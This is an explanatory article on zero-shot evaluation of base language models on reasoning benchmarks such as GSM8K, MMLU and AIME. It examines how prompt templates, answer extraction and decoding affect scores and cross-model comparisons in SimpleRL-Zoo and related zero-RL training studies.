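# Zero-shot evaluation of base language models on reasoning tasks: how prompt formats are simplified and what that does to comparisons

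## How a language model's reasoning score is produced

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text but not trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Researchers test base models on mathematics and other reasoning problems to compare pretrained models and to get a baseline for measuring what further training adds. They give the model each problem as text, let it write a continuation, and use a program to check whether the continuation contains the right answer.

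The prompt template, the fixed text that an evaluator places around the problem, matters a good deal here. Following a request to put the final answer in a box takes some skill at following instructions, and base models vary widely in that skill. Evaluators have therefore often given weak base models a simpler prompt than the stronger base models or instruction-tuned models (base models trained further to carry out requests) in the same table. Whether such scores can still be compared depends on how large the prompt's effect is and which step of the test produces it.

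### What a base model does with a bare question

Pretraining adjusts a model to assign high probability to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In such text, a mathematics problem may be followed by its solution, the next problem on an exam sheet, a list of options, or a forum comment saying the question is unclear. All of these are good continuations, but only the solution answers the problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats open base models as sentence completers that a suitable template can turn into question answerers.

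*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes several unhelpful outputs. Given a problem about the angle between two lines, the base model DeepSeek-Math-7B produced what looks like a forum reply, beginning "I'm not sure what you mean by" and ending with a question about the purpose of the exercise. On another problem, it wrote one line and then a marker that opens a system message in a chat. Mistral-Small-24B, a larger base model, wrote "Step-by-step solution:" and broke off inside such a marker. The older base model OPT failed more crudely in *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* (2023), where it repeated the question until it reached the length limit or returned nothing. These outputs are weak evidence of whether the models could have solved the problems.

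### One problem in four forms

Take an invented problem with the answer 37. An evaluator might present it in any of these ways.

| Form | Text that the model receives | Where the answer should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | A baker makes 8 trays of 12 rolls and sells 59 rolls. How many are left? | Nowhere in particular |
| Labels and a cue | Question: A baker makes 8 trays of 12 rolls and sells 59 rolls. How many are left? Answer: Let's think step by step. | Somewhere after the cue |
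| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn; the problem; a request to reason in steps and box the final answer; a marker that opens the assistant's turn | Inside the LaTeX command \boxed{} |
| Few-shot | Question: A shelf holds 5 rows of 6 jars. How many jars is that? Answer: 5 × 6 = 30. The answer is 30. (Several more of these, then the baker's problem and "Answer:") | After "The answer is" |

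The first three forms are zero-shot because they contain no worked examples. The few-shot form contains several, called demonstrations. The cue in the second form encourages the model to produce a chain of thought, or reasoning steps written before the answer. The labels make the prompt look like a page of exercises with solutions. A chat template marks system, user and assistant turns with special tokens. Instruction-tuned models have usually been trained extensively on text in this format, while a base model may have had little such training.

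A low score on any one form of a prompt is hard to interpret. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) pointed out that models can be so sensitive to wording that an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the problem is with the prompt or the model.

### From prompt to score

After the program inserts the problem into the template, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. The program can instead sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens.

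A model stops generating when it produces an end token or reaches its token limit. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) allowed most models 128 tokens in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, while Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 in their benchmark runs and Zeng and colleagues allowed 16,000. A low limit can cut off sound reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. In one error that Kojima and colleagues list, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 reached the 128-token limit just after setting up the algebra for a problem about chocolate bars. The program then extracted $12 from the unfinished text as the answer, but the answer key gave $18.

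Many base models do not stop generating text on their own, which causes problems when the output limit is high. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the share of truncated outputs. Kojima and colleagues used "Q:" as a stop signal for every model except the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, because the others would otherwise keep writing their own questions and answers.

A program called the answer extractor then finds the final answer in the output. Suppose a base model responds to the baker's problem with "96 − 59 = 37. The answer is 37. Question: A farmer has 14 cows". An extractor that takes the number after "The answer is" returns 37. One that takes the last number in the text returns 14, and one that reads only the contents of \boxed{} returns nothing. The last step compares the extracted answer with the key, so the same output gets one point with the first extractor and none with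 the other two.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows a base model and its further-trained successor giving the same correct answer to a multiple-choice question about average speed. The base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and its successor wrote the letter B in a box. The extractor reads only boxed answers, so it marked the base model wrong. Counting unread answers as errors is still better than leaving them out because, as Lyu notes, an extractor free to skip items could raise its own accuracy by skipping the hard ones.

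The last few words of a prompt can decide whether an answer is readable. Kojima and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned GPT-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, without any reasoning cue. The model scored 12.7% when the prompt ended in "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% when it ended in "The answer is". Guessing gives about 50%, so the lower score almost certainly reflects little besides outputs without a readable yes or no.

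### Benchmarks and pass rates

Four benchmarks recur in this field:

- GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in grade-school arithmetic, most of which take several steps.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics.
- AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students, with 30 problems a year across its two papers.
- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge, with four options each, so that random guessing scores 25%.

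The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves with a single output. Pass@k is the share that at least one of k sampled outputs solves. If each output independently has probability p of being correct on a problem, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 57% when p is 0.1 and k is 8. Pass@k can therefore be high even when a model usually fails on a single attempt.

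A single output per problem gives a poor estimate on a benchmark as small as AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Zeng and colleagues therefore also report an average over 32 sampled outputs per problem. With greedy decoding, the base model Qwen-2.5-7B solved one AIME 2024 problem, for a score of 3.3%. Its 32-sample average was 0.3%, or about three correct outputs in 960.

### Three factors in one score

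It helps to split the score according to where outputs are lost. Let *a* be the share of outputs that finish an answer, *r* the share of those finished answers that the extractor can read, and *c* the share of the readable answers that are correct. Then

score = *a* × *r* × *c*

This is an identity, because each factor's denominator is the previous factor's numerator. Two published measures are close to parts of this product. The answering rate is the share of outputs that attempt the question rather than merely continue its text. Liu and colleagues measured it by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, classify the outputs. It can exceed *a*, since an attempt may run out of tokens. The extraction rate, which Lyu reports, is the share of all outputs in which the extractor finds an answer, and corresponds to *a* × *r*.

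Two invented models each attempt 1,000 problems. The first is a base model with *a* = 0.70, *r* = 0.60 and *c* = 0.60. It finishes 700 answers, the extractor reads 420 of them, and 252 are correct, for a score of 25%. The second, a further-trained version of the first, has *a* = 0.99, *r* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.62, and scores 60%. A results table would show a gap of 35 points, but the models differ by only 2 points in how often a readable answer is correct. With its own *c* and the second model's *a* and *r*, the base model would score 58%. A format gain is an increase in score that occurs because training changes where or how a model writes its answers, without making more of them correct.

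Evaluators should not report *c* alone, because it can misstate a model's ability. In the example, *c* comes from 420 problems for the base model and about 970 for the second model, and the 420 are not a random sample. The base model is most likely to finish an answer within the budget on short, easy problems, which would make its *c* too high. Its *c* could also be too low, for instance if it boxes its answers only on problems that resemble competition mathematics, which tend to be harder. Since nothing is known about the other 580 problems, the base model's score under a prompt that made every answer readable could be from 25% to 83%. For the second model, the range is 60% to 63%.

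The reliability of the split between *r* and *c* depends on the extractor. A lenient extractor that takes the first number it finds will return something for nearly every output, including those that don't answer any question. This makes *r* misleadingly high and counts the failures as wrong answers in *c*.

The factors are worth separating because different causes can produce the same near-chance score. On MMLU, Zeng and colleagues measured 28.7% for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and 22.7% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. A model could score in this range by guessing on every question, or by getting 60% of its readable answers right when the extractor can read only 40% of its outputs.

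The problem also affects models with extensive training in reasoning, such as Phi-4-Reasoning. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, ran seven open models through a shared set of prompts and answer extractors. They found that some apparent failures on GSM8K and MATH, especially Phi-4-Reasoning's, came more from missing or unreadable final answers than from ordinary mistakes.

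Pass@k partly offsets these losses. If the hypothetical base model's unreadable outputs occurred at random, eight samples would include at least one readable answer on about 99% of problems. Extra samples do not help on problems where the output is unreadable every time.

### Where zero-shot baselines come from

Testing base models through prompts alone became prominent with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no demonstrations, one, and as many as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. They considered the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know what form an answer should take without seeing an example.

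Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't show that exactly one word should follow, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot. With several demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format it scored 86.4%, but with a single demonstration it scored only 72.5%, and the same format considerably lowered the smallest model's score. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score from 14.4% to 41.5%, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, which avoided the need to extract an answer.

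Two years later, Kojima and colleagues raised the zero-shot scores of large models by appending "Let's think step by step" to each question. They let the model write its reasoning, then prompted it again, with the reasoning included, for the answer alone. On GSM8K, the score of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The cue did far less for smaller models. On MultiArith, which contains 600 arithmetic word problems, the untuned GPT-3 versions with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer stayed under 2.5% with or without it, and the 13-billion-parameter OPT fell from 3.7% to 2.2%. The gain did not depend on instruction tuning. PaLM, Google's base model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, while its 8-billion-parameter version barely improved.

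For the largest GPT-3 models their MultiArith results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Prompt | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 (instruction-tuned) | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no cue | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Zero-shot with the cue | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

In the first two columns, text-davinci-001 leads the base model by 29 points with the cue alone, but the base model leads by more than 7 points with eight demonstrations. Each few-shot figure comes from a single run, and OpenAI had not published the sizes of the tuned models, so these results cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. They do show that zero-shot and few-shot comparisons on the same problems can rank a base model and a tuned model in opposite orders.

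Zero-shot scores of base models became common baselines in 2025 because of a change in training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has a model produce many outputs for problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusts the model to make the rewarded outputs more likely. Developers had usually applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek skipped that stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and trained it directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3, with rewards for accuracy and format. This method is called zero RL training, and developers have kept scaling it up, reaching a trillion parameters in *Ring-Zero* (2026). Because the method starts from a base model, the natural way to measure its success is to subtract the base model's score from the trained model's. But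 an output with no readable answer normally earns no reward for accuracy, so training can raise *a* and *r* as readily as *c*, and a base model that handles the prompt badly has the most to gain. Zeng and colleagues, who applied the method to ten base models, ran into this problem at the start and gave four of the weaker models a simpler prompt.

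## SimpleRL-Zoo: a simpler prompt for weaker base models

Zeng and colleagues tested whether zero RL training works outside the Qwen2.5 family, because most earlier attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero on smaller open models had used Qwen2.5. They trained ten base models: Qwen2.5 in five sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-Small-24B. They used roughly 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH for each model, with easier problems for most of the weaker models. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten models. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 10.6% to 22.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B from 45.9% to 61.9%.

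### Two prompts for ten models

SimpleRL-Zoo trained four of its models with a short prompt that asks only for step-by-step reasoning, and the rest with a chat template that also asks for a boxed answer.

| | Simple prompt | Complex prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Question:", the problem, "Answer:", and the cue "Let's think step by step." | A system message ("You are a helpful assistant."); a user's turn with the problem and "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}."; a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
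| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-Small-24B |

Zeng and colleagues say they gave the simple prompt to models that were weaker at following instructions, but they give no test or threshold for this weakness. Their prompt assignments do not match their own results on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether models follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.1% and got the simple prompt, while DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got the complex one despite scoring lower, at 11.5% and 14.1%. The differences are small, and the scores may themselves depend on the prompt. Still, the choice of prompts looks more like a judgment made while setting up the training runs than the result of a measurement.

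The stated purpose of the simpler prompt is to keep training stable. In preliminary experiments, models that followed instructions poorly often responded to the complex prompt with large amounts of irrelevant or nonsensical text early on, and training became unstable. Zeng and colleagues report no numbers from these experiments, so a reader cannot tell how many models they tried, how often a run failed, or whether the weaker models scored higher with the simple prompt before training began.

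The explanation is plausible given how the training algorithm, GRPO, works. For each problem, the model writes eight outputs, and a program gives each correct output a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs above the mean more likely and outputs below it less likely. If all eight outputs earn 0, they all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. A prompt that leads a weak model to write irrelevant text would make such groups more common.

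Both prompts already existed. Zeng and colleagues credit the simple one to Abel, a project in which Chern, Zou and colleagues (2023) built mathematics models using only supervised fine-tuning. The README for the SimpleRL code, HKUST NLP's *simpleRL reason*, accordingly names the two versions of the training data "abel" and "qwen". A hosted copy of one Abel model, nateraw's *gairmath-abel-7b*, has a sample input with the simple prompt's labels and cue. Abel's models had already learned to answer mathematics questions from examples, so their success with this prompt is little evidence that it suits a base model. A better reason to expect it to work is that it combines exercise-style labels with the cue that Kojima and colleagues had tested.

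The complex prompt comes from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Qwen's base models may well have seen text in this format during pretraining, but Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-Math-7B come from other companies. In the failed outputs described earlier, both produced stray chat markers, which they could have copied from the template around the question.

### A penalty for unboxed answers

SimpleRL-Zoo's default reward depends only on correctness, whereas some other projects gave rewards for following a required layout, such as a boxed final answer. Zeng and colleagues also tested a format-dependent reward, comparing the default with a second reward function that gave −1 to any output that broke the required format.

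The format penalty could harm a weak model, as a hypothetical group of eight outputs shows. Suppose three outputs are correct but unboxed, four are wrong and unboxed, and one is wrong but boxed. If the reward depends only on correctness and the checker can read unboxed answers, the three correct outputs earn 1 and become more likely. With the format penalty, all seven unboxed outputs earn −1 and the wrong boxed one earns 0. The boxed output is then the only one above the group's mean, so training favors it over the three correct ones.

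In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs grew rapidly longer early in training without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could box its answers from the start, but its accuracy later declined and its chains of thought became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a strict format penalty discourages a model from exploring different solutions, and that a reward should keep answers checkable without requiring a particular layout.

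The Llama result fits this explanation better than the Qwen one does. A model that already boxes its answers should rarely incur the penalty, so something else must have contributed to the later decline, and the experiment does not identify it. When describing the experiment, Zeng and colleagues also don't say which prompt Llama-3.1-8B received. If it was the simple prompt, the model was penalized for omitting a box that the prompt had not requested. In any case, a penalty during training differs from a request in a prompt, so the collapse does not show how many points Llama-3.1-8B would lose on a benchmark if an evaluator merely asked for a box.

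### How the training prompt enters the evaluation

Zeng and colleagues evaluated each model with the prompt it had trained on, "to ensure consistency". This keeps the prompt constant when they compare a model before and after training, but not when they compare Llama-3.1-8B, which used the simple prompt, with DeepSeek-Math-7B, which used the complex one. On GSM8K, Llama scored 39.7% before training and 79.2% after, while DeepSeek scored 28.4% and 78.5%. Llama's 11-point lead before training could come from the models, the prompts or both.

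The decoding may have differed between the base and trained models too. According to the caption of the main results table, the base models used greedy decoding and the trained models sampled at temperature 1.0, except for the 32-sample AIME averages, where both sampled. The appendix on evaluation gives a temperature of 1.0 with no exception for base models, but it may describe only the trained models.

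Zeng and colleagues had some reason to treat the two groups differently. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found that models trained at high temperatures did better when sampled at high temperatures, because greedy decoding often made them repeat themselves. Greedy decoding could help a base model by avoiding unlikely tokens, or hurt it by causing repetition. The AIME results do not settle which effect is larger. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.0% with greedy decoding and 4.5% averaged over 32 samples, which suggests that greedy decoding helped. But after training, it scored 36.7% in a single run and averaged 27.2% over 32 samples, even though both scores came from sampling at the same settings. With only 30 problems, some of the difference is likely to be chance.

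### Zero-shot baselines beside few-shot scores

Developers usually test their own base models with demonstrations, and their scores can be used to check SimpleRL-Zoo's baselines. This check is most informative on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. In SimpleRL-Zoo, Mistral-Small-24B rose from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU after training on about 8,000 mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.7% to 44.5%. Zeng and colleagues interpret such gains as evidence that training on mathematics generalizes to other tasks.

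However, the developers had measured far higher scores on the same base models before any reinforcement learning. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501* reports 80.7% with five demonstrations, and Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, reports 66.7%. The table adds five-shot scores from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, including the one for Mistral-7B. The last column is the gain from training divided by the gap between the base model's zero-shot and five-shot scores. All scores are percentages.

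| Model | Prompt in SimpleRL-Zoo | Base, zero-shot | Trained, zero-shot | Base, five-shot | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Simple | 24.9 | 34.6 | 47.5 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Simple | 35.4 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 38% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Simple | 28.0 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple | 28.7 | 44.5 | 66.7 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complex | 38.6 | 47.0 | 74.2 | 24% |
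| Qwen2.5-14B | Complex | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 96% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Complex | 31.7 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Complex | 62.7 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 96% |

None of the trained models beat its own base model's five-shot score. The three largest came within two points of that score, and the other five were at least 12 points below it. Size seems to matter more here than the prompt, since Qwen2.5-7B had the complex prompt and still closed only a quarter of the gap to its base model's five-shot score.

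Much of the gain seems to come from the model learning to give answers in a readable format. Mistral-Small-24B's base model answers 80.7% of the questions correctly after seeing five examples, so it already has most of the knowledge that the test requires. If its readable answers were correct at that rate both before and after training, and unreadable outputs scored nothing, its zero-shot scores would mean that it gave readable answers to about 39% of questions before training and 98% afterwards. It also gained 43.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and 47.1 points overall, so it must have gained more than 47.1 points on the remaining subjects. If better mathematical reasoning were the main cause, the science and mathematics subjects would probably have gained the most.

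The zero-shot baselines also distort comparisons between models. On MMLU, Mistral-Small-24B scores nearly 4 points below Qwen2.5-1.5B zero-shot but 20 points above it five-shot.

Even so, the gap between the zero-shot and five-shot scores does not prove that the whole gain comes from format, because the two tests differ in more than the demonstrations. Developers usually score five-shot MMLU by checking which option letter the model gives the highest probability, with no reasoning written out, while SimpleRL-Zoo's models wrote chains of thought. Reasoning can itself raise MMLU scores. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Meta reports 69.4% with five demonstrations and 73.0% zero-shot with a chain of thought. A trained model could therefore solve some questions that its base model could not, lose about as many others to unreadable answers, and still end up near the five-shot score.

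Results on GPQA give some evidence that training improved more than the format of the answers. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, also with four options each. On its Diamond subset, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 24.8% to 50.0% with training, and Mistral-Small-24B rose from 20.2% to 45.0%. Their developers reported five-shot GPQA scores of 32.8% and 34.4%, so here the trained models beat the few-shot baselines. The comparison is loose, because Diamond has only 198 questions and Mistral AI used a different, larger set. Still, leads of 17 and 11 points are hard to explain by format alone.

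The IFEval scores also suggest that any format skill the models learned was narrow. They rose by only 3 to 9 points across the ten models, and Mistral-Small-24B still scored just 23.5% after training. If its MMLU gain came from more readable answers, it had learned to give readable final answers without becoming much better at following instructions in general.

### What the simple prompt did for mathematics scores

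The next table shows the same comparison on GSM8K for the eight general-purpose models. The four-shot scores for the Qwen models and Mistral-7B come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The five-shot score for Mistral-Small-24B comes from Mistral AI's model card. The eight-shot score for Llama-3.1-8B comes from *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later project on reinforcement learning with Llama models.

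| Model | Prompt in SimpleRL-Zoo | Base, zero-shot | Trained, zero-shot | Base, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Simple | 36.7 | 49.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Simple | 55.7 | 74.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Simple | 21.2 | 75.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple | 39.7 | 79.2 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complex | 88.2 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Complex | 91.6 | 94.4 | 90.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Complex | 78.6 | 92.0 | 80.7 |
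| Qwen2.5-32B | Complex | 92.9 | 95.9 | 92.9 |

The GSM8K figure on Mistral AI's card may be a copying error, because the card gives the same number, 80.73, for MMLU. Mistral AI's announcement of the model, *Mistral Small 3* (2025), supports the MMLU figure with a score of over 81%, but the GSM8K figure has no separate support. However, the model's few-shot and zero-shot scores are similarly close on MATH, at 46.0% with four demonstrations on the full benchmark and 43.6% zero-shot on MATH-500.

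Before training, all four models with the simple prompt scored 5 to 15 points below their few-shot results, while the four general-purpose models with the complex prompt were within 3 points of theirs. The two specialized mathematics models also had the complex prompt but fell much further short. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 28.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 65.5%, compared with few-shot scores of about 64% in the DeepSeekMath paper and 92% in the Qwen2.5-Math technical report. The simple prompt may well have kept training stable, but it did not bring the weaker models' baselines up to their few-shot scores. Among the general-purpose models, the zero-shot baselines therefore exaggerate the differences between the two prompt groups. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, one from each group, differ by 32.5 points zero-shot but only 16.9 few-shot and 17.3 after training. Chern and colleagues had avoided part of this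 problem in the Abel project by testing each model both zero-shot and few-shot and reporting the higher score. Their figure for Mistral-7B on GSM8K is 37.8%, compared with SimpleRL-Zoo's zero-shot 21.2%.

The same prompt can be adequate for one benchmark and poor for another. With the complex prompt, Mistral-Small-24B came close to its few-shot score on GSM8K but fell 49 points short of it on MMLU. A request for a boxed final answer suits a word problem whose answer is a number. On a multiple-choice question, a base model might box the text of an option when the program checks for a letter, or discuss the options without choosing one.

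Prompt format is also a less plausible explanation for the gains on GSM8K than for those on MMLU, because every trained model in the table beat its base model's few-shot score. For Mistral-7B, demonstrations account for 15 of the 54 points gained. However, the result is less impressive than it looks, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on GSM8K's own training problems. Zeng and colleagues offer rising pass@k scores as further evidence that training did more than reorder answers that the models could already produce. Later work isolated the effect of format more directly by scoring the same stored outputs from SimpleRL models with a second answer extractor.

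### Prompts in later projects

In OctoThinker, Wang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with a simple prompt that had only the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around the problem. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and its scores improved, but Llama's outputs typically began with an empty box and then repeated themselves up to the limit of 4,096 tokens. They later abandoned the simple prompt, which was evidently not enough to keep the training of a small Llama model stable.

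Wang and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in pretraining, so they trained Llama further on mathematical text and worked solutions before reinforcement learning. When the solutions contained long chains of thought, reinforcement learning became unstable again, with sudden jumps in output length. They then tried a longer prompt, adapted from another project. The prompt describes a conversation in which the assistant thinks before answering, and includes an instruction to box the answer because a program will extract it. With this prompt, output length rose smoothly. Accuracy still fell late in training, but they made the prompt their default for all later experiments. When they also raised the output limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the run lasted longer and accuracy kept improving.

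This seems to contradict SimpleRL-Zoo, where the more demanding prompt caused the instability, but both the models and the prompts were different. Wang and colleagues were no longer training a plain Llama base model when they changed the prompt, and the final OctoThinker models were also trained on instruction-following data, which made up a tenth of the last mixture before reinforcement learning. OctoThinker's "complex template" writes the speakers' names as ordinary text and does not use Qwen's chat markers. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model needs some instruction-following ability before a detailed prompt helps it, but neither project tested this by running both prompts on the same models before and after instruction-following training.

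Wang and colleagues tested most base models with demonstrations and the reinforcement-trained models without them. This sets a stronger baseline than SimpleRL-Zoo's, but the models are tested differently before and after training. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B gained little from its first round of reinforcement learning, and its GSM8K score fell.

Researchers were still using different prompts for different model sizes in August 2026. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) used a SimpleRL-style chat template for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, it used a short prompt with the labels "Question:" and "Solution:" and no instruction to box the answer. The smaller models wrote the openings of solutions for a larger model to complete, so it was less important that a program could find a final answer in their output.

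## Three prompt templates tested on the same base models

SimpleRL-Zoo gave each base model a single prompt, so its scores can't be used to compare prompts on the same model. Liu and colleagues made that comparison in March 2025 by testing base models with two templates and with no template, then training one of the models with each of the three prompts. The larger of the two Qwen2.5-Math models they benchmarked averaged between 0% and 38%, depending on the prompt.

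### Which models answer a bare question

The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, describes in ordinary text a conversation in which the assistant thinks before answering. It specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, and it ends with the opening reasoning tag. The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's chat markers and a system message with instructions to reason step by step and box the final answer. With no template, the model receives only the question.

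Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. For each model, they chose the template with the highest answering rate, measured with GPT-4o-mini.

The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template and tried to answer every question that way. Llama-3.1-8B and both DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by far the largest model tested, answered least often without a template. Whether a base model answers a question without a template therefore seems to depend more on the kind of text it was trained on than on its ability. The result casts some doubt on SimpleRL-Zoo's choice of a Qwen-style chat template for DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose zero-shot GSM8K score was about 36 points below its few-shot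 score.

With the chosen templates, all the models solved enough problems within eight attempts for reinforcement learning to have correct answers to reward. The Qwen2.5 models had the highest pass@8, higher even than DeepSeek-V3-Base. That ranking may be unreliable, because the questions came from a public training set that a developer could legitimately have included in pretraining.

### Benchmark scores with each prompt

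An answering rate does not measure correctness, so Liu and colleagues also ran the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five benchmarks, with greedy decoding. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC (the competition that precedes AIME), Minerva Math (university-level problems), and OlympiadBench. The scores are percentages.

| Model and prompt | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
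|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, four demonstrations | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1.5B, R1 template | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.5B, Qwen-Math template | 20.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B, no template | 16.7 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| 7B, four demonstrations | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 |
| 7B, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
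| 7B, Qwen-Math template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 7B, no template | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

The published table lists the 7B model's AIME score without a template as 0.2, which must be a misprint for 20.0. A single output on each of 30 problems cannot give 0.2%, and the printed average of 38.2 is correct only if the model solved six of the problems, or 20%.

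The R1 template reduced the 7B model's accuracy to almost zero, even on MATH-500, where it solved 69% of the problems from the bare question. The model was clearly able to solve many of these problems, but accuracy alone cannot show at which step the template made it fail. The template also reversed the ranking of the two models, from a 5-point lead for the 7B model with no template to a lead of almost 8 points for the 1.5B model.

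Liu and colleagues report that models score about 60% higher, in relative terms, with the bare question than with four demonstrations. However, the four-shot scores probably come from a separate evaluation. The four-shot AMC scores, 20.0% and 22.5%, are impossible on the set of 83 problems that the other AMC scores fit. They match 8 and 9 correct answers out of 40, and a 40-problem AMC set exists. Leaving AMC out reduces the advantage to about 50% for the 7B model and 56% for the 1.5B model. That is still large, so few-shot scores, which were usually the stronger baseline for SimpleRL-Zoo's models, can also understate what a base model can do.

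These results also complicate the practice of giving weaker models simpler prompts. The Qwen2.5-Math models are strong at mathematics for their size, yet they did best with the simplest possible prompt.

### How the starting template changes the size of a gain

Liu and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each of the three prompts, using a modified version of GRPO. They repeated this with four sets of questions, ranging from about 2,000 basic arithmetic and algebra problems to a varied collection of 57,000. With a suitable question set, the average benchmark score reached about 40% whichever prompt they used. The apparent gain from training therefore depends mostly on the model's score before training.

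To see how much, let *t* be the training template and *b* the best prompt known for the base model. Then

trained(*t*) − base(*t*) = [trained(*t*) − base(*b*)] + [base(*b*) − base(*t*)]

The second bracket is the score the base model loses because of the template. Training can recover it without improving the model beyond what it could already do with a better prompt. A final score of 40% splits as follows, in percentage points.

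| Training prompt | Base score | Apparent gain | Loss due to the template | Gain over the best base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 15.8 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| No template | 33.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 6.9 |

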